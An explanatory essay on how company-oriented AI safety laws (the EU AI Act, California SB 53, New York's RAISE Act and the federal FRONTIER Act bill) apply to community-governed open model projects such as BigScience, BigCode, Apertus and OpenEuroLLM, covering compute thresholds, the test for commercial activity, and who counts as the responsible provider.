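# How AI safety rules written for companies apply to community-governed open model projects

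## What are community-governed model projects, and what do company-based safety rules assume?

A community-governed model project builds an open AI model. Several institutions or volunteers share the decisions, or a nonprofit makes them with open participation. The best-known language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Research collectives, universities, public computing centres and nonprofits also train language models, and they usually let anyone download the result.

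Legislators have written safety rules for those who train large models. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The developer in all these laws closely resembles a company. It trains a model, controls who has access to it, earns money, employs the people who did the work, and will still exist next year. Some community-governed projects fit that description fairly well, while others hardly fit it at all. The difference depends on how a model is made and who can make decisions about it or sign for it.

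### How developers make and release a large model

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations chosen by its developers, and weights, or parameters, which are a very large set of numbers set by training. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 position paper that Hugging Face, GitHub and three other organisations also signed, contrasts this with ordinary software. A programmer who has a program's source code can usually explain what the program does, but someone who has only a model's weights cannot do the same for the model, because its behaviour also depends on the training data and procedure, which are not apparent from the finished system. Much regulation of models therefore concerns documentation.

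Building a model starts with collecting data, cleaning it and checking the rights to it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of the work into three stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model until it learns the general patterns of language, saving snapshots (checkpoints) as they go. Most of the computing happens at this stage. StarCoderBase, a code model with 15.5 billion parameters, took about 320,000 hours of processing on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. To decide which models are big enough to regulate, the laws mostly count the arithmetic operations in training, known as training compute.

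Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it on examples of instructions and good answers, adjust it to human preferences and add filtering against harmful output. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests mostly at this stage.

The last stage is reuse, which begins with release. A company that keeps its weights private sells access over the internet and can change the model or switch it off. A developer that releases open weights uploads them to a hosting repository, usually the Hugging Face Hub, run by the company Hugging Face. The Hub held almost two million models when Linåker and colleagues wrote, though 1% of them accounted for 99% of downloads. A licence sets the terms of use. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 allow nearly everything, while a responsible-use licence lets anyone use the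 model but forbids listed harmful uses, such as generating malware. Either way, anyone with the file can run it privately, fine-tune it (train it further on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost) and upload the altered version, and the original developer cannot recall the copies.

### Who decides, and who can sign

BigScience is the hard case for safety rules written for companies. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), who took part in the project, trace it in *BigScience* to conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and staff of GENCI and IDRIS, the French organisations that built and operate the Jean Zay supercomputer. These led to a request for a large grant of computing time, and then to a research workshop that set out to train one multilingual model, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. The workshop ran from May 2021 to July 2022, according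 to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023). *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that more than 1,200 people registered and that hundreds of them contributed directly to something the project released.

Two accounts of BigScience differ on how it made decisions. Akiki and colleagues describe 30 working groups that worked by consensus, each addressing the concerns of everyone with a stake or relevant expertise before moving on. Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed participants later, report that Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say. They also report that between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time, that most of Hugging Face's employees took part, and that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. The two accounts are compatible, since the groups can settle most questions by consensus while someone at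 the top settles the rest. BigScience's *Organisation* page also listed a steering committee, with Wolf as general chair. But a regulator who read only one account would look for the decision-maker either in the working groups or at Hugging Face, depending on which account it was.

Signing is a separate problem, because nobody incorporated BigScience. In CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, the French research minister called it a "consortium", which suggests a founding agreement and a list of members. The participants called it a workshop or an open research collaboration. Such a body generally cannot hold a grant or make a contract in its own name, so one of the institutions around it has to, and it is far from clear that this institution represents a thousand volunteers.

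BigCode, which was inspired by BigScience and trained the StarCoder models, began with a research collaboration agreement between Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. The agreement also set the terms on which others could join. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports 675 participants in May 2023. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit. A steering committee with one leader from each company approved new working groups and broke ties, and the two companies supplied the GPUs. The companies also provided the equivalent of six full-time employees, and the organisers estimate that volunteers did at least as much work. The volunteers therefore contributed substantially, but two identifiable companies had the final say.

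An incorporated nonprofit is simpler still, since the same body makes decisions and signs agreements. EleutherAI began as a grassroots group that wanted to reproduce large closed models in public, and had released over two dozen language models by 2023 with the help of computing grants. Anyone can join its chat server and propose a project, or lead one when the staff have no time. But the core team keeps control of the software libraries that thousands of outsiders depend on. "We are the decision makers," one of its developers told Linåker and colleagues, adding that BigScience's government by committee seemed slow and inefficient. Ai2, the nonprofit institute behind the OLMo models, is closer to an ordinary research laboratory. Its staff have authority over development, though it relies heavily on partners and donors, who gain some informal influence.

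A publicly funded consortium has many possible signatories, and a grant agreement assigns their roles. OpenGPT-X brought together ten German research centres, universities and companies, led by Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute. Under its agreement, the technical university in Dresden, for instance, handled evaluation. Training the project's model, Teuken-7B, took 800,000 publicly funded GPU hours. Other publicly funded collaborations between institutions include OpenEuroLLM, which the EU funds, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which developed its Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

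Training networks open to anyone with hardware seem, at first sight, the furthest from the company pattern. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that at least 70 separate participants helped to pre-train over ordinary internet links. Each participant trained a full copy of the model on an assigned slice of data, then posted a heavily compressed record of the changes. A validator tested whether a participant's changes improved the model and selected up to 20 contributions per round, and everyone applied the combined result. A blockchain network, Bittensor, coordinated the participants, and a reward scheme encouraged them to contribute. Earlier networks such as INTELLECT-1 had admitted only approved participants.

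In practice, "anyone" meant anyone with data-centre equipment, since the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The post-training took place outside the network. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark judged the result to be the sort of model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

The people involved also disagree about who was in charge. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor and alleged that the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves held the real authority over it, as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied forcing the company out and said he had no power to suspend the network's payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Steeves and Covenant's founder had earlier co-written the paper on the validator.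 If two people that close to the design cannot agree on who controls the network, an outside authority will have difficulty determining it.

A more radical design splits the model itself among contributors. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven consecutive sections, and the paper states that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Yet the developer, Pluralis Research, hosted the services that saved checkpoints, and a single gatekeeper program admitted every machine. A company that saves checkpoints of the whole run seems to have the model in every sense a regulator would care about. By contrast, none of the contributors could hand the model over, test it or delete it.

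### Few people before release, many after

Evidence about how such projects work in general is limited, and the interview study by Linåker and colleagues is the broadest available. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. They started with text-generation models on the Hub that others had adapted more than 100 times and selected the 250 most downloaded. That list included no community-driven projects, so the researchers added the ones they knew about, and 11 of the 17 interviewees came from this hand-picked group. One researcher coded each transcript, a second reviewed the codes, and the interviewees could check the results.

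The study is good evidence of what arrangements exist but poor evidence of how common they are. Most projects had a single spokesperson, who had reason to describe the collaboration favorably. Failed and obscure projects are absent, as its authors note. One of the four authors also works for Hugging Face, which appears in the study as a model developer, BigScience's coordinator and the main host.

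The paper identifies five forms of governance. A project may be led by one company (Meta's Llama), one research institute (Ai2's OLMo) or several institutes under a joint agreement (OpenGPT-X). A grassroots project may be sponsored by a nonprofit (EleutherAI's Pythia models) or a company (BigScience). The boundaries between these forms are not always clear. Aya, a multilingual project with over 3,000 contributors, came from the nonprofit arm of the startup Cohere, and the paper classifies it as nonprofit-sponsored in the results but company-sponsored in the discussion. That difference could matter a great deal for legal responsibility.

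In all five forms, far more people take part after a model's release than before it. Pre-training needs scarce expertise and computers, so a small team does it. The Polish foundation SpeakLeash has about 100 active community members and some 3,500 passive ones, who built data tools and gave over 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic language, but an internal team does most of the training. One of its developers said that involving 300 people would be "very unoptimized". Post-training is nearly as closed, and outside help usually comes from a trusted partner who tries out an unfinished version. After release, many more people work on the models. A Meta interviewee said that people had uploaded around 60,000 altered versions of Llama models.

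The word "community" may mislead in two ways. A small group of identifiable people tends to make the choices that safety rules mostly cover, such as what to train on, what to test and whether to publish. BigScience is a partial exception, since its volunteers worked on data, design and evaluation from the beginning. Later changes come from thousands of people who were never admitted to the project and whom nobody can list.

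Linåker and colleagues also call it striking that safety was largely absent from their findings. However, their interview guide covered collaboration, motives and governance, so participants may not have mentioned safety because they weren't asked about it.

### Five assumptions in the rules

The two state laws address the frontier developer, someone who has trained or begun to train a model above a very high compute threshold, and put extra duties on large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act addresses the provider: the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. The main duties are these:

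- Under the AI Act, providers document the model, inform those who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU also appoint a representative inside it.
- For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, providers also evaluate and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.
- In both states, frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what New York wants in it.
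- Large frontier developers also write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.
- Frontier developers report safety incidents, within 15 days in California (24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent) and 72 hours in New York.
- In California, they may not retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns.

These duties are based on five assumptions about the developer. One or two of them do not hold for a nonprofit like Ai2, and arguably none hold for BigScience.

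Company-based safety rules assume that the developer is one legal entity. Each law places its duties on a "person" or body, and the state laws extend beyond that person mainly to its affiliates. *California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. This definition fits a parent company and its subsidiaries, but universities and volunteers who work together on a model do not control one another, and the group they form may not count as a "person".

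Company-based safety rules assume that the developer controls the weights. Someone can secure a model, or repair it after an incident, only if they have the weights and can keep others from getting them. Open release ends that control by design, and in a network like Covenant's, participants have full copies even before release.

Company-based safety rules assume that a developer earns revenue. California counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York first used compute to identify large developers, then switched to revenue in its 2026 amendment (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Revenue is a fair proxy for a company's size and ability to pay for compliance, but a poor one for a project that runs on grants and donated computing. BigScience, for example, told applicants on its *How to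 join* page that ready-to-use models for production were not the goal.

Company-based safety rules assume that employees do the work. California protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing or managing risk, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York's final text has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In a community-governed project, a volunteer who finds a dangerous flaw may have no employer, or may work for a university that has no say in the project.

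Finally, company-based rules assume that the developer continues to exist. Incident reporting depends on someone still receiving complaints, and New York's transparency report must include a way to contact the developer. BigScience ended in 2022, and its former members have collaborated less intensively since, but its model remains available. An interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that many open AI projects last a month or two and then disappear. A workshop that has ended has no equivalent of the administrator who normally handles the remaining obligations of a company in liquidation.

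## Which projects do the rules reach?

Several well-known models from community-governed projects are large enough for the AI Act's basic rules to apply. None is near the compute threshold at which the laws of California and New York begin to apply. Apertus-70B, one of the largest, used about a sixteenth of that compute. For now, whether the rules reach these projects is mostly a question of EU law. The answer depends partly on training compute and partly on what counts as "commercial activity", a phrase from EU product law that does not fit well when a university gives away a language model.

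### The EU's two compute thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text (including code) or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and the Act's preamble mentions one billion parameters as a sign of generality.

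The rule of thumb does not hold when a model's abilities clearly contradict it. A model that only forecasts the weather or only transcribes speech is outside the definition, however much compute was used to train it. This matters for multi-institution science projects, many of which build such specialised models. The definition also covers an unusually capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

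The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, in its spring 2025 consultation, and explains in a footnote why it raised the figure to 10^23. The earlier list of reference models included several below 10^23, but academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them for research only, and the Commission judged them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". The change affects EleutherAI's Pythia-12B, which lies between the two figures. The footnote is not an exemption, so a research nonprofit whose model exceeds 10^23 FLOP can cite it as little more than evidence of what the Commission thinks the Act is for. The guidelines themselves do not bind providers. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

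The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. That may be before training starts, because developers reserve computing time in advance. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission treats that standard as changing over time, so a project that crosses the threshold some years after the leading companies did should find this easier to show. But the duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

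The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for that amendment mainly concerned the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems and included postponing their deadlines. The proposal did not change the definition of a provider or the 10^25 presumption. The 10^23 figure comes from the guidelines, which the Commission can revise without an amendment to the Act.

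### Working out a model's compute

For the usual kind of language model, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. During training, each token passes forward through the network, at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much, and the two together make six. Tokens that a developer uses repeatedly count each time. Applied to the rounded parameter and token counts that four projects have published, the formula gives these results:

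| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B (EleutherAI, 2023) | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2, 2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss AI Initiative, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |

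The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would not move any of these models across a threshold. Apertus would reach 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, so a publicly funded successor could well fall under the Act's heaviest duties.

Other models are harder to place. StarCoderBase, the BigCode model with 15.5 billion parameters, was trained on about one trillion tokens, which gives 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower threshold. The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In an example with A100 chips, which BigCode also used, the Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, StarCoderBase's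 320,000 GPU hours come to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The two estimates agree only if the chips averaged about 27% of their peak speed. The estimate from parameters and tokens is probably better, because the hardware estimate depends on a guess about utilisation. But a volunteer acting in good faith could place the model on either side of the threshold.

Below the systemic-risk level, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights. This benefits training networks such as Covenant's, because contributions that the validator rejects do not count. The Commission counts more compute for the 10^25 test, where developers must include compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. They can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs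 the new model learned from.

The compliance deadline also depends on when a model was released. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Apertus and Olmo 3 came out after the duties began to apply, so they get no such delay. If BLOOM is in scope, its deadline falls five years after the BigScience workshop ended. The Commission does not expect providers to retrain old models or recover information about training data that is no longer available, but they have to disclose and justify the gaps.

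### Adding up merged and modified models

With open weights, someone can build a model without training one, by averaging the weights of two models with the same architecture and uploading the result, at almost no cost. For the systemic-risk test, the European Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights in a merged model. Merging two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for presuming systemic risk. The compute used to produce existing weights also counts when a developer starts further training from them.

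People mostly merge related models, such as two fine-tuned versions of one base model, and the guidelines do not specify whether to count the base model's compute once or twice. For two versions of Apertus-70B, the total is about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the base model is counted once and 1.3 × 10^25 if it is counted twice, and only the second total exceeds the Act's 10^25 threshold. Counting it once seems the better reading, because the Act refers to the computation used for training and the base model was trained only once. The question also affects established developers such as Ai2, which averages the weights of several late training runs when it makes its Olmo models.

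Under the Commission's rule of thumb, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model whose size stays the same, that means training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used, or about 122 billion for BLOOM and five trillion for Apertus. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, either 3.3 × 10^22 or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level, so nearly all the altered versions on the Hugging Face Hub fall below it.

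Under the two compute thresholds alone, a person who merges two large models can produce a model that is presumed to carry systemic risk without becoming its provider. Averaging weights involves no new training, so the person seems to stay far below the one-third mark, even if the merged model has more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute behind it. The one-third mark is only indicative, however, and the Commission could still find that a particular merge significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks.

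### When does research end and commercial activity begin?

A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP can still fall outside the Act under two research exclusions. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This protects an open project during training, but not once it releases the model as intended. Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This helps a group that shares a model among researchers, but a project whose open licence lets anyone use its model for any purpose, including business, can hardly claim that research is the sole purpose. A research-only licence would strengthen the claim, but if the claim failed, that licence would also deprive the project of the open-source exemption.

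The Act's duties apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". A model supplied for free can still be in scope. The European Commission lists a first upload to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing a model on the market, but it does not explain when such an upload by a university or nonprofit is commercial. For that, it refers readers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules.

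The Blue Guide defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Nonprofits can act in such a context, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply products, what the products are and their intentions as suppliers. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count. The Blue Guide was written mainly for products such as toys and machines. A charity's occasional sale reaches a few dozen people, whereas one upload of a model can reach the whole EU. Someone could therefore argue that scale should matter more than regularity, though neither the Act nor the Blue Guide makes that argument.

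Supporters of a broad reading can point to the open-source exemption, which covers only models that nobody monetises and removes only some duties. If giving away a model were never commercial, the exemption would be unnecessary. This is a good argument against excluding all free models, but a weaker one for including those released by universities. Companies also give models away, often to attract customers to their other products, and they would still need the exemption even if a university's upload fell outside the Act.

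The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. According to its preamble, supplying free and open-source software that the manufacturer does not monetise should not count as commercial activity. The AI Act has no equivalent statement for general-purpose models. This omission could be an oversight or a deliberate choice, but the Commission's unqualified example of a repository upload fits a deliberate choice somewhat better.

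Under this test, a university department that uploads one model alongside a paper probably has a good case that it falls outside the rules. Ai2 probably has a weaker case because, although it is a nonprofit, it regularly releases models under licences that allow business use. OpenGPT-X's model is fairly clearly in a business-related context, since the project's members included companies, and Covenant AI is itself a company. BigScience is again difficult to classify. It was a one-off research workshop that did not aim at production-ready models, but Hugging Face, a company whose business benefits from popular open models, coordinated it.

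A project that wrongly assumes the rules don't apply to it risks a fine. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for a project with little or no turnover is €15 million. A fine of that size on a university consortium seems very unlikely, because the Commission can consider the circumstances and promises a proportionate approach. It is still safer for a project above 10^23 FLOP to assume that it is in scope.

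A developer can also clearly and unequivocally rule out distribution and use of its model in the EU. A company that later builds the model into a product for the EU then becomes the provider instead of the developer. But a ban on European use is hard to reconcile with a licence meant to let everyone use the model.

### California and New York

Neither California's nor New York's law has a market test like the EU's. California's law sets the compute threshold for frontier developers at 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a free download counts. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute,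 a think tank.

The threshold is far more computation than community-governed projects have used. On the Commission's assumptions for an H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation), 10^26 operations take about 56 million GPU hours. OpenGPT-X had 800,000 GPU hours for Teuken-7B, although on different chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, 56 million hours would cost about $110 million. A government could pay that, so the lack of community-governed projects this large today is due more to budgets than to technology.

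California counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification. But the definition covers only computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so someone who downloads a very large open model and fine-tunes it with little computing power does not become a frontier developer.

The same wording could also exempt a large collaboration. Suppose ten independent institutions jointly train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, each supplying a tenth. Each has used 2 × 10^25, well below the threshold, and none is an affiliate of another. The law applies to the project only if the collaboration itself counts as a "person", or if one member counts as having used everyone's computing power. The chapter itself does not define "person". This gap is much less likely to arise with companies. No project has come close to testing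 it, and a court might well refuse to let developers avoid the law by dividing the computation among themselves.

### Universities, grants and donated computing

Both states classify a frontier developer as large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, even if none of that revenue came from AI. A big research university with a hospital easily takes in more than that from tuition, patients and grants. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California would treat it like a leading AI company. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would not be a large developer, because investment is not revenue.

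New York avoids the first of these results by exempting accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that shares a publicly subsidised computing centre. California's definitions contain no such exception. New York's exemption depends on the type of institution, not the type of work, so Ai2 or EleutherAI could do the same research as a university and not be exempt. In a mixed consortium, the university members would be exempt and the others would not, so it becomes more important to know which member is the developer.

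It is harder to say whether grants count, because California's statute does not define "gross revenues". American nonprofits report grants and gifts as revenue on their annual tax return, Form 990, and a regulator could reasonably start there. The law's purpose also supports counting grants. AGORA's text directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition so that it covers "well-resourced frontier developers", and a nonprofit with a $600 million grant is well resourced.

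Donated computing is the main difficulty. Form 990 revenue excludes donated services and the donated use of equipment, so a project could receive hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of supercomputer time and report almost no revenue. Ordinary accounting rules for American nonprofits do count many such gifts as revenue, at their fair value. A project's revenue would therefore depend on which rules a regulator used. A donor's own revenue counts towards the project's only if the donor controls the project. The French organisations that gave BigScience its computing time, for instance, did not control it in the way a parent company controls a subsidiary.

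By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider input from academics, the open-source community and others, and prefer tests that outsiders can verify. Any change to the definitions is up to the legislature.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

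The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would test for size differently. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier developers. A developer would be large if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" category, with outside assessments by licensed organisations, would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

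The spending condition avoids both of the odd results under the state laws. A university with a large hospital would not count as large unless it also spent $1 billion on AI, while a start-up with heavy spending and modest sales would. The revenue condition still matters for grant-funded projects. A nonprofit that spent $1 billion in grants on a model and had no other income would be a large developer only if grants count as revenue. Like California's law, the bill does not define gross revenue.

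The bill defines spending as "amounts paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A project that receives computing time as a gift has paid nothing for it, so the gift probably would not count. If a public computing centre takes part as a full member, its costs remain its own, because the bill combines spending only among affiliates. The more a project relies on contributions in kind, the smaller it looks under the bill. That is reasonable for a volunteer effort on borrowed machines, but less so for a national programme with its own supercomputer, which could have as much capacity as a company in the large category.

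The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *frontier act section by section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If hardware and training methods keep improving, a smaller project might one day build a dangerous model using fewer than 10^26 operations, and bringing it under the law would take another act of Congress.

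The bill will probably not become law in its present form this year. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, with no further action as of September. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and it is unclear what they will do about AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on the subject because they want to keep their own jurisdiction. On November 19, three House members from both parties published an outline of a competing proposal (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

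If Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act again, the thresholds in the state laws may not matter for long. The sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace, according to the commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. Unless those laws are displaced, a project that passes 10^26 operations will have to work out which rules apply to it in each state.

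## Who answers for a model that no single company built?

Under the AI Act, responsibility for a collectively built model usually falls on the coordinator, the member that leads the project. This works fairly well for a consortium with a grant agreement. It also works for most training networks, because a company usually backs them, but it works badly for a workshop like BigScience. American law has no rule about coordinators, so the question there is whether a group counts as a "person" and, if so, whether its members are liable for what it did.

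### The coordinator rule

Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, a provider can be any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A supercomputing centre that only lends its machines to a project does not meet this definition, because it neither develops the model nor places it on the market.

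An unincorporated group could only be an "other body". The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses the same words to define who is responsible for personal data. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a body without legal personality can meet that definition (case C-231/22, about Belgium's official journal). The comparison is limited because the journal was a government service, backed by the state and with duties under Belgian law. The ruling would still make it hard to argue that "body" means only a company or a registered association.

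The European Commission applies the definition to typical situations in section 3.1.1 of its guidelines. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider, so hosting nearly two million models doesn't make Hugging Face their provider. If a collaborative or consortium has its members or others develop a model and then places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the collaborative or consortium itself. The Commission wants to assess each case separately.

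The guidelines don't define "coordinator" or list facts that would move responsibility from the coordinator to the group. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary on the widely used reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that who is responsible depends on "contractual arrangements", a phrase that does not appear in section 3.1.1. The addition is sensible if it means that a contract is evidence of who did what. But members can't choose the provider by contract if the facts show that someone else is the provider, and at most they can agree to share the coordinator's costs.

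The coordinator rule also fits poorly with the Act's definition of a provider, which requires releasing a model under the provider's *own* name. A consortium normally uses the project's name, so on a strict reading the consortium rather than the coordinator is the provider. The Commission's usual answer works only if the project's name counts as the coordinator's.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that an organisation which puts its brand on somebody else's general-purpose model should become its provider, because it lends the model its reputation and profits from the resulting trust. By the same logic, a consortium would be the provider of a model released under its name. The argument for holding the coordinator responsible is more practical, because it has an address, a bank account and usually a legal department. The GDPR avoids this choice by letting several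 bodies be "joint controllers", but the AI Act has no such category for providers.

### BigScience

BLOOM is on the Hugging Face Hub under the "bigscience" account. Its licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", which, read literally, means hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand.

BigScience itself fits the Act's definition best, because it had a name, a website and a steering committee, and it released the model as its own work. But it has no legal existence apart from its participants, and the workshop is over. In France, where the supercomputer and several of the organisers were based, an unregistered association cannot own property or sue in its own name. A regulator that addressed a decision to BigScience would have nobody to deliver it to and no assets to enforce it against.

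Hugging Face is the obvious candidate for coordinator, since one of its founders chaired the project and most of its staff took part. It would presumably reply that working groups made most of the decisions by consensus, that hundreds of the contributors worked for other organizations or had no employer, and that the model doesn't carry its name. It might add that hosting a model does not make it a provider. That is true but doesn't help much, because Hugging Face also led the project.

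The Commission would probably turn to Hugging Face anyway, because it is the only candidate that could easily do something about the model today. For example, it could add a summary of the training data before BLOOM's deadline in August 2027, if the Act covers BLOOM. A court might still find that the company never placed BLOOM on the market under its own name.

This definition is unlikely to cover the individual volunteers. Although a natural person can be a provider and the licence names the participants collectively, someone who cleaned Basque text for a few weeks neither developed the model nor released it in their own name. GENCI and IDRIS, which supplied the computing time, are in a similar position.

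A smaller question is who counts as the coordinator of BigCode, the successor project. Hugging Face and ServiceNow led it as equals, but the guidelines refer to "the coordinator" in the singular.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, a current example, published its first official model, Prelude 9B, on December 3, 2026 (Cornelißen, *Prelude 9B*, 2026). The announcement describes a text-only base model that the consortium trained on about 10 trillion tokens using Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Training its 9.1 billion parameters took roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, several times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. Like Apertus, the model came out too late for the transition period.

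An EU funding page, the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, lists Charles University in Prague as the project's coordinator and puts the EU's contribution at €20.65 million. The university also calls itself the main coordinator. On the Commission's usual answer, that makes it the provider.

The guidelines leave open whether "coordinator" means whoever actually runs the project or has the administrative meaning already used in EU funding. Under the EU's standard grant agreement, the coordinator passes reports and money between the funder and the other members. Each member owns the results it produces, and members who produce something together own it jointly. A university can therefore coordinate a grant without having much say over the weights.

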